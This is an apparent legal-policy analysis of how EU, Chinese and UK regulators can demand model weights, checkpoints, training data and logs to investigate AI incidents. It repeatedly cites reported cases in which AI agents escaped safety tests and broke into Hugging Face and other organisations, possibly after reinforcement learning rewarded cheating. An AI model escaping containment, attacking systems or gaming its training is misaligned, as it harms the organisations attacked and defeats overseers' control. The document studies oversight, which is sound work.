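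Penalties also differ between systems and models. The AI Office can impose daily penalty payments of up to 5% of average daily income or turnover to force a company to answer a binding request about a system or to submit to an inspection. For models, the gap that Uuk pointed out remains. The final implementing regulation mentions periodic penalties in its rules on time limits but gives no grounds for imposing them.

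Article 75a also gives the AI Office the market surveillance authorities' power over the training datasets of high-risk systems. This is the AI Office's only explicit power over training datasets, and for now it is of limited use. The main duties for high-risk systems do not apply until 2 December 2027, or 2 August 2028 for those in regulated products. A general chatbot or coding agent is also unlikely to be high-risk. Even if a system is high-risk, its developer may argue that the power covers only the datasets used to adapt the model for that purpose, not the vast corpus used to train the original model.

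The Commission might be able to get evidence about a model by inspecting a system that contains it. Inspectors can copy data "relevant to the execution of their tasks", and those tasks concern the rules that apply to the system, such as the ban on prohibited uses. A suspected breach of one of those rules might justify copying training records that bear on it. The Omnibus limits the use of the information to the purposes of the AI Act as a whole, which seems to allow its use in a case about the model.

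A developer would object that the AI Office was using its powers over a product to escape the limits on its powers over the model. The preamble to the European Parliament and Council's regulation forbids using one set of powers over systems to escape the limits on another, but it does not address this case. Geography may be a bigger obstacle, because most leading developers train their models in the United States and inspectors can enter premises only in the EU. The Omnibus allows remote inspections, but inspectors would still need someone to give them log-ins to the US servers.

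### Secrecy, experts and staff

Article 78 protects the secrets of companies that comply. According to CCIA Europe, it limits officials to data strictly necessary for their work and requires them to have adequate cybersecurity. CCIA Europe complained that the draft regulation ignored these duties. The final version expressly extends them to outside experts, who must also commit to maintaining security protocols. CCIA Europe had also asked that experts be required to delete what they have obtained when their appointment ends, but the final version does not require this.

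Developers also worry that the Commission's case file could expose their secrets to competitors. A company facing a fine has a right to see the evidence against it, and some of that evidence may come from a competitor. Under the European Commission's regulation, the Commission gives unredacted documents only to named outside lawyers, economists and technical experts, who may not pass them to the company. In exceptional cases it can withhold a document even from them. If the Commission wants to disclose something that a company considers secret, the company has one week to object, which is very little time to review thousands of training records. Weights that never leave the developer's machines, however, would not be in the file.

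The Commission can appoint independent experts to carry out evaluations, either through an open call or directly from the scientific panel. It must consider an expert's contracts with developers over at least the previous 12 months. Uuk recommended a declaration of interests, broader checks covering research funding, advisory roles and gifts of computing power, and a 12-month ban on joining a developer afterwards. The Commission required the declaration but imposed no ban. Stricter rules would leave fewer qualified experts to choose from, since many of the people who know how to trace a behaviour through a training run learned to do it at one of these companies.

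Staff numbers are a greater constraint than secrecy. Christoph cites the think tank Pour Demain, which recommends that at least 160 people supervise general-purpose models by 2030, several times the AI Office's enforcement staff in 2026. The Omnibus also made the office responsible for supervising systems, but its preamble only urges the Commission to provide enough permanent staff with technical expertise. The office can recover its costs from companies that break the rules on systems, but only after doing the work.

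The power to set throughput requirements helps a little, because the developer's computers can do the heavy processing, but people still have to design the tests and judge the results. The current team could probably manage one serious investigation into how training caused an incident, but would struggle with three at once.

### An access decision, item by item

Suppose a company sells its most capable model in the EU, and agents running it have broken into a hospital's computers. The company's logs contain no user request for this. The AI Office suspects that reinforcement learning rewarded the behaviour.

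The decision would rest on the systemic-risk ground in Article 92, so the Commission would not need to send a request for information first. The Commission would have to state the decision's purpose, and the developer would only have to provide what that purpose requires. If the purpose is "to find out whether the model is dangerous", the current weights may be enough. A better version would be "to find out whether the model's training created a risk that persists in this model or would recur in others trained the same way", because that would require checkpoints.

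The decision would also set a deadline, warn of fines under Article 101 and specify the technical conditions. An investigator would want the following.

| Demand | Support in the text | Strength |
|---|---|---|
| Run the current model through an API, at least 3,000 times per scenario | Article 92; throughput requirements in Article 2 of the regulation | Explicit |
| Work with the current weights on the developer's hardware, and inspect and change the system's state | Article 2 of the regulation | Explicit, though a developer could challenge the regulation |
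| Test a version without safeguards | "All the elements" of the model; employee-level access | Good, but not explicit |
| Test ten checkpoints from the reinforcement-learning stage | The same phrases, if an earlier state counts as the same model | Arguable |
| Examine the training tasks and scoring rules used between two of those checkpoints | "Source code" in Article 92, or "additional information" in Article 91 | Arguable |
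| Read the model's attempts and scores from that period | "Additional information" in Article 91 | Good, if the request is narrow |
| Copy the entire pre-training corpus | Possibly "additional information" in Article 91 | Weak |
| Question the engineers who designed the tasks | Article 75a, during an inspection of a system | None for the model alone |
| Have the developer retrain from a checkpoint with different scoring | None | None |

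The Commission would do well to split this list, using an Article 92 decision for the model and its checkpoints and an Article 91 request for the training tasks, scores and transcripts. A dispute over whether a scoring rule is "information" would then not delay testing of the weights.

The most serious omission is retraining, which is the surest test of the cause. The Act lets the Commission examine what a developer already has, but these articles do not let it order a new experiment. Evaluators with access to a checkpoint and its training environment might run a small retraining experiment themselves. It is unclear whether they may, because the regulation allows them to modify the system's state "during interaction with the model", and a developer could reasonably argue that this does not cover further training.

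## Whether EU powers cover models still in testing

The Commission's powers over general-purpose AI models may not cover the model that did most of the hacking at Hugging Face, because OpenAI never released it. The AI Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models "used for research, development or prototyping activities before they are placed on the market". Article 2 separately excludes research, testing and development activity more broadly, until the model or system reaches the market.

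Placing a model on the market means supplying it in the EU for the first time, for payment or free, in the course of a commercial activity. The Act imposes duties on a "provider", meaning someone who develops a model and places it on the market. A Chinese legal commentary published by Huxiu in September 2026 concluded from these definitions that the duties to document a model, test it and report serious incidents all presuppose a release. Its author, Zhang Ying, still considered the treatment of tests that a company runs before release seriously open to argument.

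### The case that testing is out of reach

Barry Scannell, a partner at the law firm William Fry, told Euronews that the Act "very clearly doesn't apply" to development and testing. He thought its drafters had never envisaged agents escaping from tests, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which retells the Euronews report. He also called it "a bit of a stretch" to claim that an agent's escape counts as its developer putting it into service. Benifei and his three fellow MEPs read the law similarly, which is why they want to change it.

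The ordinary meaning of the words supports Scannell's reading. OpenAI did not supply the research model to Hugging Face or anyone else. Agents running the model broke into Hugging Face's servers. Recital 97, a paragraph in the Act's preamble, also states that developers' duties apply once a model is on the market.

The Commission probably can't rely on Article 2's exception for "testing in real-world conditions", even though the agents reached real systems. The Act defines such testing as a temporary trial of an AI system for its intended purpose, outside a laboratory or simulation, to gather data and check that the system conforms to the rules. That would cover a deliberate field trial, but OpenAI had meant to keep its test sealed off.

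### The Commission's reading

The Commission claims that it can enforce the Act from the testing phase onwards if a loss of control affects the EU's internal market. Bot Mutiny, citing Euronews, reports that the Commission compares such a loss of control to a virus escaping a laboratory. Hugging Face operates worldwide, and the incident affected some of its EU customers.

The virus comparison is a good argument for giving the Commission this power, but neither exclusion mentions loss of control. The definition of systemic risk does include an effect on the EU market, but it only helps classify models that the Act already covers. The Commission therefore has to find support elsewhere in the text.

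Recital 97 gives some support for covering models still in testing. It describes the excluded models as those used for the "sole purpose" of research, development and prototyping, a condition missing from the definition itself. It also exempts a company's purely internal use of its own model, but only if that use is not essential to a product or service for others and does not affect people's rights. A research model that writes code for a commercial product might fail the first of these two conditions, and one that steals personal data might fail the second. The recital adds that models with systemic risk should always be subject to the relevant duties. However, courts use recitals to interpret unclear articles, not to override clear ones, and the same recital ties those duties to a model's release.

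The Commission's July 2025 guidelines treat a model's lifecycle as starting with the large pre-training run. They count all later development by the same company, before or after release, as part of the same model. They also list certain internal uses as placing a model on the market, including uses that affect the rights of people in the EU.

On this approach, a research model could fall under the Act because it shares a pre-training run with a model that the company sells. That would suit an attribution inquiry, in which the investigator wants to follow one set of weights through successive stages of training. But the guidelines are only the Commission's interpretation, which a court may reject. They also give weaker support for covering a model that the company pre-trained in a separate run and never sold in any form.

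The duty to notify is another argument that the Act applies before a model is released. Developers must tell the Commission when they know they are developing one of the most advanced models, according to the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*. The Act presumes that a model belongs in this class once its training has used more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, a total that a developer can usually predict before training ends. The duty would make little sense if the Act had no effect before release. But a developer can answer that the duty gives the Commission time to prepare for a model on its way to the market, and is weak evidence that the Act covers one that will never be released.

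### Some of the models were already on sale

GPT-5.6 Sol, a commercial product, also took part in the Hugging Face attack. Anadolu Agency reported in July 2026 that Anthropic's Opus 4.7, Mythos 5 and an internal model had broken into three outside organisations. The research exclusion stops applying to a model once its developer places it on the market, even if the developer continues testing it. The Commission would therefore need to establish whether each named model was tested before or after its release.

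OpenAI could argue that the version it tested, with some safeguards off, was not the version it sold. This argument would be weak if the weights were the same, because a filter around a model is not part of the model. It would be stronger if OpenAI had trained the tested version further, although the guidelines would still treat both versions as one model.

The Commission might also be able to use its jurisdiction over GPT-5.6 Sol to obtain records about the research model. Under Article 91, it could ask how OpenAI assessed the risk that GPT-5.6 Sol would escape human control, then request records of the research model's behaviour as evidence of what OpenAI knew. The European Commission's *General FAQ* explains that the technical documentation OpenAI must keep for a released model includes details of that model's development. With this approach, the Commission would not have to decide whether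 the research model is itself legally a general-purpose model.

This route is much less useful under Article 92, because that article gives access to a model, not to information about a company's conduct. The Commission could examine GPT-5.6 Sol's weights without settling the dispute over whether its powers cover models still in testing, but it would probably have to win that dispute to run the research model.

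OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, when developers' duties had been in force for almost a year but the Commission could not yet impose fines. The regulation's text in the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* (2026) gives the Commission five years from the conduct to impose a fine, but a developer would also have a serious objection to a fine for something it did before that power began on 2 August. The Commission can more safely ask about the events of July to judge whether the company complies now.

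### The first requests for information

The Commission very probably sent its first requests on 24 August 2026. Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents model developers in the EU, gives that date in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. A Commission spokesman had confirmed requests to more than 30 companies by 26 August, as Borak reported in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (2026). A legal briefing on Mondaq gives 29 August, which is probably when Virkkunen announced the requests. That day was a Saturday, and she posted about them on LinkedIn that weekend, according to The Star's *EU questions dozens of companies using new AI powers* (2026).

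Mätzler also reports that the letters were titled "Simple request for information". In EU competition law, a company may ignore a simple request, though the Commission can fine it for a misleading answer. It has to comply only if the Commission adopts a formal decision. Mondaq notes that the AI Act now makes the same distinction for AI systems under the AI Office's supervision.

Article 91 makes no such distinction for models, and Article 101 allows a fine for ignoring a request. The German news agency dpa reported that Virkkunen described the requests to Chinese companies as binding (Rhein-Zeitung, *KI-Angriffe*, 2026). A simple request to a model developer is therefore probably binding, even though it is called a request.

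A developer could still argue that the Commission chose a title with a settled meaning and led the company to believe that replying was optional. Article 91 also requires each letter to warn of fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers, but not for failing to answer, and simple requests in competition law carry the same kind of warning. The Commission could avoid this argument by stating in its next letter that an answer is compulsory.

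Accounts differ on how many companies received the copyright questions. Virkkunen said about 20, while Mondaq describes more than 30 that had neither published a detailed summary of their training content nor taken part in informal talks with the AI Office. Virkkunen's figure fits the Commission's total better, since about 10 other companies received the safety questions. Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act Enforcement Starts With AI Lab Security Requests* (2026) reports that, according to Virkkunen, the Commission left out some developers because it was already in close dialogue with them.

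The safety questions covered security, external evaluation and how companies monitor the use of their models. On security, the Commission asked whether models run in environments they cannot escape, according to Constantin's report of Virkkunen's remarks to the scientific panel on 9 October. Virkkunen told reporters in an interview covered by TVN24 that the letters came with guidance on conducting external evaluations. The Commission also asked developers of models with systemic risk about their additional duties under Article 55.

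OpenAI and Anthropic had told the Commission about their incidents before going public. At the end of July, one official said the Commission would see whether to follow up "more formally", according to The Indian Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*. Both companies then volunteered documents, but the AI Office found information missing, and formal requests followed. Nobody has disclosed what was missing, or whether the requests were part of the August round or came in separate letters.

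No publicly reported request has sought model weights, checkpoints, raw training data or logs. The copyright questions concerned summaries of training data, and a company can answer questions about how it monitors customers without producing logs. The letters are not public, so one of them may have asked for more.

The AI Office has since continued to gather advice, convening a special meeting of the scientific panel on 9 October to discuss losses of control and how well people can monitor models, according to the European Commission's *AI scientific panel*. Experts warned Virkkunen that many incidents may go unreported and that more capable models tend to drift further from what their designers intended, according to a Euronews report relayed by Bot Mutiny. In November the panel contributed its questions about every breach of containment. Public reports up to early December do not describe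 a formal proceeding against either company or an order for access under Article 92.

The Commission can use these powers without opening a formal proceeding. If it closes a proceeding based on incomplete, incorrect or misleading information, it can reopen the case. A developer that leaves an awkward training record out of its reply therefore risks having the case reopened later.

### Data protection law

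Harshvardhan Pandit, a researcher at Trinity College Dublin, told AFP in a report carried by The New Indian Express that the EU also has laws on data protection and cybersecurity. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) is the most useful of these for an unreleased model because it applies whenever a company within its scope processes personal data. Training a model on text that contains people's names counts as processing personal data, even if no one ever sells the model.

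Under Article 58 of the GDPR, a national data protection authority can order a company to provide any information the authority needs for its tasks, audit the company, and obtain access to all personal data and other necessary information. It can also enter premises and examine data-processing equipment, subject to EU and national procedural law. A company that refuses access can be fined up to €20 million or 4% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

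These words cover raw training data much more clearly than Articles 91 and 92 of the AI Act do. They also cover logs that contain users' conversations or other personal details. If escaped agents had copied personal data from a company in the EU, an authority could demand the logs to find out whose data the agents took and where it went, and those logs might also show what the model was trying to do.

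It is less clear whether model weights count as personal data. Some models can reproduce personal details from their training data, and in December 2024 the European Data Protection Board, which brings the national authorities together, concluded that a model trained on personal data is not always anonymous. Authorities have to judge case by case how likely it is that someone could extract personal data from the model. Hamburg's data protection authority had earlier argued that large language models do not store personal data. Even on that view, an authority might demand access to the weights as information it needs to check how the company trained the model.

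The main limitation is that a data protection authority can use its powers only to enforce data protection law, so it cannot demand every training record just because a model attacked someone. A reinforcement-learning environment of artificial programming tasks may contain no personal data, so the authority would have to explain why it needed the environment's scoring rules. It might be able to justify the request if the agents had stolen personal data, because the GDPR requires companies to protect such data and the scoring rules could show whether training had encouraged the theft.

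The GDPR's reach also depends on location. It covers processing connected with a company's establishment in the EU, or with offering services to people there or monitoring their behaviour. That includes training on European users' chats, but it is less certain whether it includes a US laboratory's training run on text it collected from the public web. If a company's main EU establishment is in Ireland, the Irish Data Protection Commission normally leads the investigation, but its inspectors would have the same trouble reaching US servers as inspectors from the AI Office.

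The Irish authority has already used data protection law against the training of a model. In August 2024 it went to the High Court in Dublin over X's use of European users' public posts to train xAI's chatbot, Grok. X agreed to stop using the posts it had collected between early May and the start of August. In April 2025 the authority opened an inquiry into the same practice. The court action halted a use of training data, which is different from obtaining the data to find out how it shaped the model.

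### The Digital Services Act and Grok

The Digital Services Act (DSA) governs online platforms and search engines. The Commission's powers under the DSA are strongest over services with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. In January 2026 the Commission opened a formal investigation into X over Grok, after manipulated sexual images and possible child sexual abuse material appeared on the platform, as Help Net Security reported in *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope*. The Commission set out to examine whether X had properly assessed and reduced the risks of Grok's features before deploying them in the EU.

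The Commission can demand information from X under the DSA, by simple request or binding decision, and can interview people who consent. It can inspect premises, copy records and require X to give access to and explain its IT systems, algorithms and data handling. It can separately order access to databases and algorithms to monitor compliance. It can also request information from, and inspect, other businesses that may know about a suspected infringement, which could include xAI as the model's developer.

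The word "algorithms" is more useful to an investigator than "documents" because a trained model computes its outputs from its weights. The Commission therefore has a good argument that access to the algorithm includes access to the weights. It could also ask for the image datasets and filters that explain why Grok produced the material. The public record of the case's opening in January does not show that the Commission has asked for any of these, and opening a case is not a finding that X broke the law.

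The DSA also requires a very large platform to assess the risks of a new feature before deploying it, if the feature is likely to have a critical impact on those risks. The Commission can therefore ask for tests that X ran, or should have run, before giving its users access to Grok's new functions. This power would not cover a research model that no large platform used or planned to use, so it would have given the Commission no clear way to investigate the Hugging Face tests.

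### What would settle the question

A court could settle the question if the Commission ordered OpenAI to give access to the research model under Article 92 and OpenAI challenged the decision. The case would go first to the EU's General Court, with an appeal on points of law to the Court of Justice. OpenAI could ask the judges to suspend the order in the meantime, because an evaluation is hard to undo. A fine for refusing a request would raise the same issue, and so might a damages claim in a national court. The national court could refer questions about the Act's meaning to the Court of Justice.

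The August letters are unlikely to produce that ruling directly. A company normally has two months, plus ten days for distance, to challenge a binding EU act, so the deadline for challenging letters sent on 24 August passed in early November. If the letters were not binding, the companies probably could not have challenged them at all.

Parliament and the member states could settle the question sooner by changing the definition, for example by limiting the exclusion to models that stay within a secure test environment. New guidelines would be even quicker but would not bind the courts. Until one of these happens, the Commission has good reason to build its cases on GPT-5.6 Sol and other released models. A dispute over the research model alone would give the clearest answer, but if the Commission lost, developers could cite the judgment against later requests about models they had not yet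 sold.

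## China's supervisory access to training data and algorithms

Chinese law explicitly mentions training data, unlike Articles 91 and 92 of the EU AI Act. A company that offers a chatbot to the public in China must explain to inspectors where its training data came from, how much of it there is and how the company labelled it. It is only partly right to say that this gives China the widest access of any government to what goes into a model. The rules entitle inspectors mainly to explanations, they exempt models not offered to the public, and officials use them mostly to control what chatbots say.

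### How the rules fit together

The central text is the Interim Measures for generative AI, which the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the country's internet regulator, issued with six other bodies in July 2023. Article 17 requires providers of services with "public opinion properties or the capacity for social mobilization" to carry out a security assessment and file their algorithms with the government (*Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*, 2023, translation in AGORA). An earlier draft would have required an assessment from every public generative AI service (Library of Congress, 2023). Regulators read the narrower final wording broadly, so it excludes fewer services than it seems to.

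The assessment duty follows a 2018 procedure for online services that can influence public opinion. The filing duty comes from the 2022 rules on recommendation algorithms, which cover software that generates content as well as software that chooses what appears in a user's feed. A provider has ten working days after launch to report the algorithm's type and field of use and submit its own assessment of it. It must also keep network logs and give inspectors technical and data support.

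The deep synthesis rules, in force since January 2023, impose similar duties on services that use AI to generate or alter text, images, sound or video. They also cover companies that supply the technology to such services, so a developer cannot avoid these duties by referring inspectors to its customers.

Article 19 of the Interim Measures requires providers under inspection to explain the "source, scale, type, labeling rules, algorithm mechanism, etc. of their training data" and to give "necessary technical, data, and other support and assistance" (translation published by CYRILLA, a database of digital-rights law). Officials must keep confidential any commercial secrets they learn.

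Two general laws support these rules. The Cybersecurity Law requires companies that run networks to keep network logs for at least six months, cooperate with inspections, and help the police and state security bodies with criminal and national-security cases. Amendments in force since January 2026 provide for closer monitoring of AI risks and raise the top fine for the worst security failures to 10 million yuan (about $1.4 million), but they create no specific right to training records. The Data Security Law of 2021 requires organisations to cooperate when the police or state security bodies need data for an investigation and have followed an approval procedure.

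### What a filing involves

A developer normally files its model with the CAC's provincial office, which passes the application to Beijing. The filing usually contains an application form, a safety self-assessment, the user agreement, the labelling rules, a list of blocked keywords and a set of test questions. The regulator therefore receives a report on the training data but does not routinely receive the data itself.

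The national standard GB/T 45654-2025, *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*, describes what the assessment should check (State Administration for Market Regulation and Standardization Administration of China, 2025). It took effect on 1 November 2025. The "T" marks it as recommended, not compulsory, but its introduction says that it supports filing, so a company that ignored it would risk having its application rejected.

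Under the standard, a company must sample each source of data before collecting from it, and again afterwards. If more than 5% of the content is "illegal and unhealthy", the company may not use that source. It must then filter everything that remains. An appendix, labelled "for reference", gives methods for checking the result:

| Check | Smallest sample | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|
| People review training items | 4,000 items of each type, such as text or images | 96% acceptable |
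| Software scans training items | 10% of each type | 98% acceptable |
| Collection records for data the company gathered itself | 1,000 items | A record for every item |
| People review the model's answers | 1,000 questions | 90% acceptable |
| Software scans the model's answers | 1,000 questions | 90% acceptable |
| Questions the model should refuse | 300 questions | At least 95% refused |
| Questions the model should answer | 300 questions | At most 5% refused |

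For both reviews of answers, the company draws questions from a bank of at least 2,000, which it updates monthly. The bank covers 31 kinds of risk, with at least 50 questions on each of the 17 that concern political values or discrimination. The company must also update weekly a separate library of at least 10,000 keywords, which helps software find forbidden content. The questions that a model should answer include some about China's political system, history and culture, so that a developer cannot pass by making its model refuse every sensitive subject.

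Under the standard, developers should also keep records that an investigator could use. Data that a company collects itself needs a record of its source and collection time. Assessors check logs of who labelled the data and who reviewed the labels, and they read training records that describe the developer's safety work, test results and any search for backdoors (hidden behaviours triggered by a particular input). Developers should also back up their data and models, but the purpose is to keep the service running. A copy of the current model would probably be enough, and the standard sets no period for keeping old checkpoints.

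CSET, the Georgetown University research centre that translated the standard, questions how enforceable its stricter measures are, because Chinese companies compete fiercely and replace their models quickly. A later draft, which China's National Data Administration published in November 2026, "supports" keeping records of where data came from and how companies processed it, according to IT之家's *国家数据局：建立人工智能企业输出的风险防控机制，支持和鼓励为数据付费*, but does not require it.

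### What inspectors can demand

Article 19 gives inspectors a clear right to an explanation of the training data. They can very probably require samples too, since a developer could hardly support an inspection of data without showing any. Unlike the EU's implementing regulation, which names weights, Article 19 does not mention model weights or checkpoints. An inspector who wanted them would have to rely on the provision for technical, data and other support, and argue that access was "necessary".

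The scoring rules used in reinforcement learning are a borderline case under Article 19, which covers labelling rules. The national standard defines labelling to include "automatically applying specific information" to data on the basis of responses to prompts, which arguably describes a program that scores a model's attempts. However, the standard also requires at least one reviewer to approve every label used for safety training. This would be unworkable for millions of automated scores, which suggests that the drafters were thinking of datasets that people compile and check. An inspector could instead rely on the phrase "algorithm mechanism", though in both English translations it refers to the training data.

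The exact wording of the rules may matter less in China than it would in the EU. Under Article 21, penalties come from the general laws, and where those laws set no penalty, officials can issue warnings, order corrections and eventually suspend the service. A company that needs the CAC's approval for its next model has little reason to argue with it about the meaning of "necessary", and Chinese developers seldom challenge regulators in court. Inspectors may therefore be able to obtain much more than the text entitles them to, but how much more is hard to know because such requests would rarely become public.

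### Models that fall outside the rules

Article 2 of the Interim Measures exempts companies and research institutions that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the public in mainland China. A research model like the one behind most of the Hugging Face attack would be exempt, as would a tool a company built only for its own staff. The Measures count companies that provide a service through an API as providers, but it is less clear whether an API sold only to businesses is a service to the public. It is also unclear whether a developer provides such a service by publishing a model's weights for others to run.

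The exemption applies only to the Interim Measures. The Cybersecurity Law has no equivalent exception for research, so if a Chinese laboratory's AI agents broke into another company's servers, the police could demand logs and technical help even if the model had never been released. This would probably be the strongest way to get evidence after a serious incident. However, it is a general investigative power, and police in many other countries have similar ones, so it does little to support the claim that China's AI rules give regulators unusual access.

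### What regulators have done with their access

Filing is routine, and the CAC had listed 346 completed filings for generative AI services by the end of March 2025. Much less is known about inspections. The *Financial Times* reported in July 2024 that CAC officials were testing models with batches of questions, many of them politically sensitive, and reviewing training data. An employee of an AI company in Hangzhou told the newspaper that a team of officials had carried out its audit in the company's conference room. This account does not establish whether the officials copied any data or ran the model at different stages of training.

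Official announcements are mostly about content. During a 2026 campaign against AI misuse, regulators removed more than 5.61 million pieces of content and acted against over 49,000 accounts and 2,400 websites and apps, according to Xinhua's *China cracks down on AI misuse* (2026). The targets included false information, impersonation and material harmful to minors. Xinhua says that services such as ByteDance's Doubao and Alibaba's Qwen tightened their review of training content, but does not describe any inspection of a training corpus.

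The rules on human-like interaction services, in force since 15 July 2026, also concern how a service treats its users. They cover chatbots that imitate a human personality and engage people emotionally. The December 2025 draft would have required a new security assessment when a service reached one million registered users or 100,000 monthly users. The *South China Morning Post* reported that ByteDance and Alibaba planned to disable custom human-like agents before the rules took effect. Disabling a feature protects users but gives regulators no information about how the model came to behave as it did.

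### Whether the same access could trace a failure to training

The checks in the national standard would be poor at finding the cause of an incident like the one at Hugging Face. Its 31 risks include subversion, obscenity, discrimination and copyright infringement, but none involves a model cheating on tasks, deceiving its operators or attacking computers. In its translation of the standard's 2024 predecessor, TC260's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*, CSET said that some of the risks were recognised internationally and others were specific to China's tightly censored internet. An assessor using such a list could approve every training task that taught a model to cheat, because the tasks would contain nothing unlawful.

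Random sampling can estimate what proportion of a corpus is obscene, but an investigator looking for a cause needs a targeted search. If 1,000 episodes that rewarded cheating were scattered among a billion training items, a random sample of 4,000 items would have about a 0.4% chance of including even one of them.

Inspectors could still use Article 19 to conduct a better inquiry. They could ask for the labelling rules in force when the behaviour appeared, request an explanation of the training method and have the developer's engineers run tests as "technical support". A cooperative company could give them everything they needed. The CAC knows about the problem. Global Times' *Top cyber regulator warns AI risks including algorithms opacity, OpenClaw-like agent hijack* reports that Wang Lihong, a deputy head of the CAC's cybersecurity bureau, said opaque algorithms make faults difficult to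 identify and correct, and mentioned frontier models that had escaped from safety tests. TC260, the standards committee behind GB/T 45654, made preventing loss of control a principle of its *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026), which is non-binding guidance.

### Drafts that could change the position

China has planned a general AI law since 2023 (DigiChina's *Forum*, 2023). On 3 November 2026 Wang Luomeng, an official at the country's main economic planning agency, said the government was speeding up legislation on the development of models as well as their use. He added that developers should disclose safety risks, incidents and vulnerabilities, according to the South Korean broadcaster SBS. A law that covered development could apply to the internal research models that the Interim Measures exempt.

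In July the CAC also published a revised draft of the general regulation on internet services. According to a China Central Television summary, the draft would require services with public-opinion properties to carry out security assessments. This would put the duty into a regulation that ranks above the Interim Measures, but it would not by itself give inspectors access to weights or checkpoints.

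On 16 October, China's commerce and science ministries proposed requiring licences to export the core technology of the most advanced AI models, including weights, "key checkpoints" and source code. According to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026), a model would qualify if it used at least 10²⁶ operations in training, had at least two trillion parameters (the numbers that make up its weights), or ranked among the world's top ten on any of several measures. The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026) reports a further condition, that the model was trained on "important data" (broadly, data whose leak could endanger national security, the economy or public safety).

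An interim registration system took effect immediately, and DeepSeek and MiniMax had completed registrations by 22 October, according to IT之家's *DeepSeek、MiniMax 已顺利履行登记手续，完成开源和海外授权使用*. Registrants tell the ministry who will receive the technology and what the recipients will use it for, but the form does not give officials a copy of the model or its training records.

These controls could make it harder for foreign regulators to investigate Chinese developers, several of which received the European Commission's requests in August. The Data Security Law already forbids companies from giving data stored in China to foreign judicial or law-enforcement bodies without official approval, and this could well apply to the Commission. If the export draft becomes law, developers would probably also need a licence to send the Commission an unpublished checkpoint. The commerce ministry says that offering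 a model through an API is not a technology export, so the Commission could still test the finished model through an API.

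## The UK communications regulator's information powers over AI chatbots

Britain has no general law on AI models. Ofcom, which oversees broadcasting, telecoms and online safety, probably has the most detailed powers over chatbot companies of any British regulator. It can make a company run a test and let officials watch. But most of its powers apply only to certain kinds of online service, and those powers may not cover a chatbot that talks privately with one person.

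### The powers and what each could reach

Ofcom's main tool is the information notice. Section 100 of the Online Safety Act 2023 lets Ofcom demand any information it requires for its online safety work. A dataset or a file of weights is information in the ordinary sense of the word, so Ofcom can argue for access to either more easily than the European Commission can under Article 91 of the AI Act, which is worded less clearly. The main limit is that a demand must be proportionate to how Ofcom will use the information, so a demand for an entire training corpus to explain one bad conversation would probably fail.

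Ofcom can also make a company "obtain or generate" information. A developer might have to search its logs for similar conversations, or run a model thousands of times and report the results. Those words could arguably cover retraining a model from an earlier checkpoint, which the Commission cannot order. But retraining is expensive, and a court might well find such an order disproportionate.

Under section 100(3), Ofcom can require a company to let an official watch remotely, in real time, as its algorithms operate or it performs a test. The official sees how the model behaves but does not get a copy of it. Ofcom's *Online Safety Information Gathering Guidance* separately covers notices that require tests.

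Ofcom can also send information notices to third parties, according to Lewis Silkin's *Ofcom issues final guidance on information gathering powers under Online Safety Act* (2025). Many chatbots run on a model that another company trained, and Ofcom could ask that company for records, provided it needed them to supervise a service that the Act covers. It could not require a remote demonstration from a company that was only a third party.

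The other powers apply to providers of regulated services:

- **Skilled person's report (section 104).** Ofcom can appoint an outside expert, or make the provider appoint one, to examine a possible breach or a risk. The provider pays, and its staff must give the expert reasonable help. An expert in testing models could work with the weights on the provider's own machines.
- **Interviews (section 106).** During an investigation, Ofcom can require current and former employees to answer questions. The EU AI Act gives no such power in a case about a model alone.
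- **Entry, inspection and audit (section 107 and Schedule 12).** Inspectors can enter business premises in the UK, after giving notice or with a magistrate's warrant, and Ofcom can audit a provider's compliance. Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London, and OpenAI and Anthropic have offices there, but the servers that hold their weights may be abroad.

| Power | Weights | Training data | Conversation logs |
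|---|---|---|---|
| Information notice | Arguable, but a copy would be hard to justify | Good, if the request is narrow | Explicit for a named user |
| Remote viewing | Ofcom can watch the model run | Weak | New test conversations only |
| Skilled person's report | Good, on the provider's machines | Good | Good |
| Interview | Staff's account only | Staff's account only | Staff's account only |
| Entry, inspection or audit | Possible, if staff can open them from the UK | The same | The same |

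These are interpretations of general wording, as the sections do not mention model weights or training data. No court has ruled on whether the sections cover either.

A provider that fails to comply with an information notice can be fined up to £18 million or 10% of its worldwide revenue, whichever is greater. Failing to comply is also a crime, as is knowingly giving false information or destroying what the notice demands. Under section 103, Ofcom can require a company to name a senior manager responsible for its response. If the company then commits one of these offences, a named manager who failed to take all reasonable steps to prevent it is personally liable under section 110. The maximum sentence for an information offence is two years in prison.

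Ofcom's fines for failing to answer information requests have so far been small. In October 2025 it fined the message board 4chan £20,000 for ignoring requests for its risk assessment and its revenue, plus £100 a day for up to 60 days, for a maximum of £26,000. Nearly a year later it fined the pornography site Xgroovy £30,000 for not answering a request and £700,000 for failing to check ages, according to Mondaq's *UK Online Safety Update*. A £30,000 fine would matter little to a large AI developer, which would have more reason to worry about the criminal liability of a manager who lives in London.

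### An information notice after a harm to a user

Suppose a companion app lets people design chatbot characters and publish them for others to use. A 15-year-old girl in Leeds tells one of these characters that she wants to hurt herself. It encourages her, and she ends up in hospital. The app runs on a model that its owner licensed from a larger developer and then trained further.

The Act covers the app because its users share characters with one another. It requires the app's owner to protect children from content that encourages self-harm. To find out whether the owner's training of the chatbot caused the reply, Ofcom could send a notice demanding the following.

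1. The girl's conversations with the character, including the hidden instructions that its creator wrote. Section 100(2) expressly covers a named individual's use of a service.
2. A count of other conversations in the past six months in which a character encouraged self-harm, with a sample of them. The owner would have to generate this by searching its logs.
3. The results of a test in which the owner puts the girl's last messages to the model 3,000 times with the character's instructions and 3,000 times without them. It would do this on the current model and on the version from before the last round of training. An Ofcom specialist would watch part of the test remotely.
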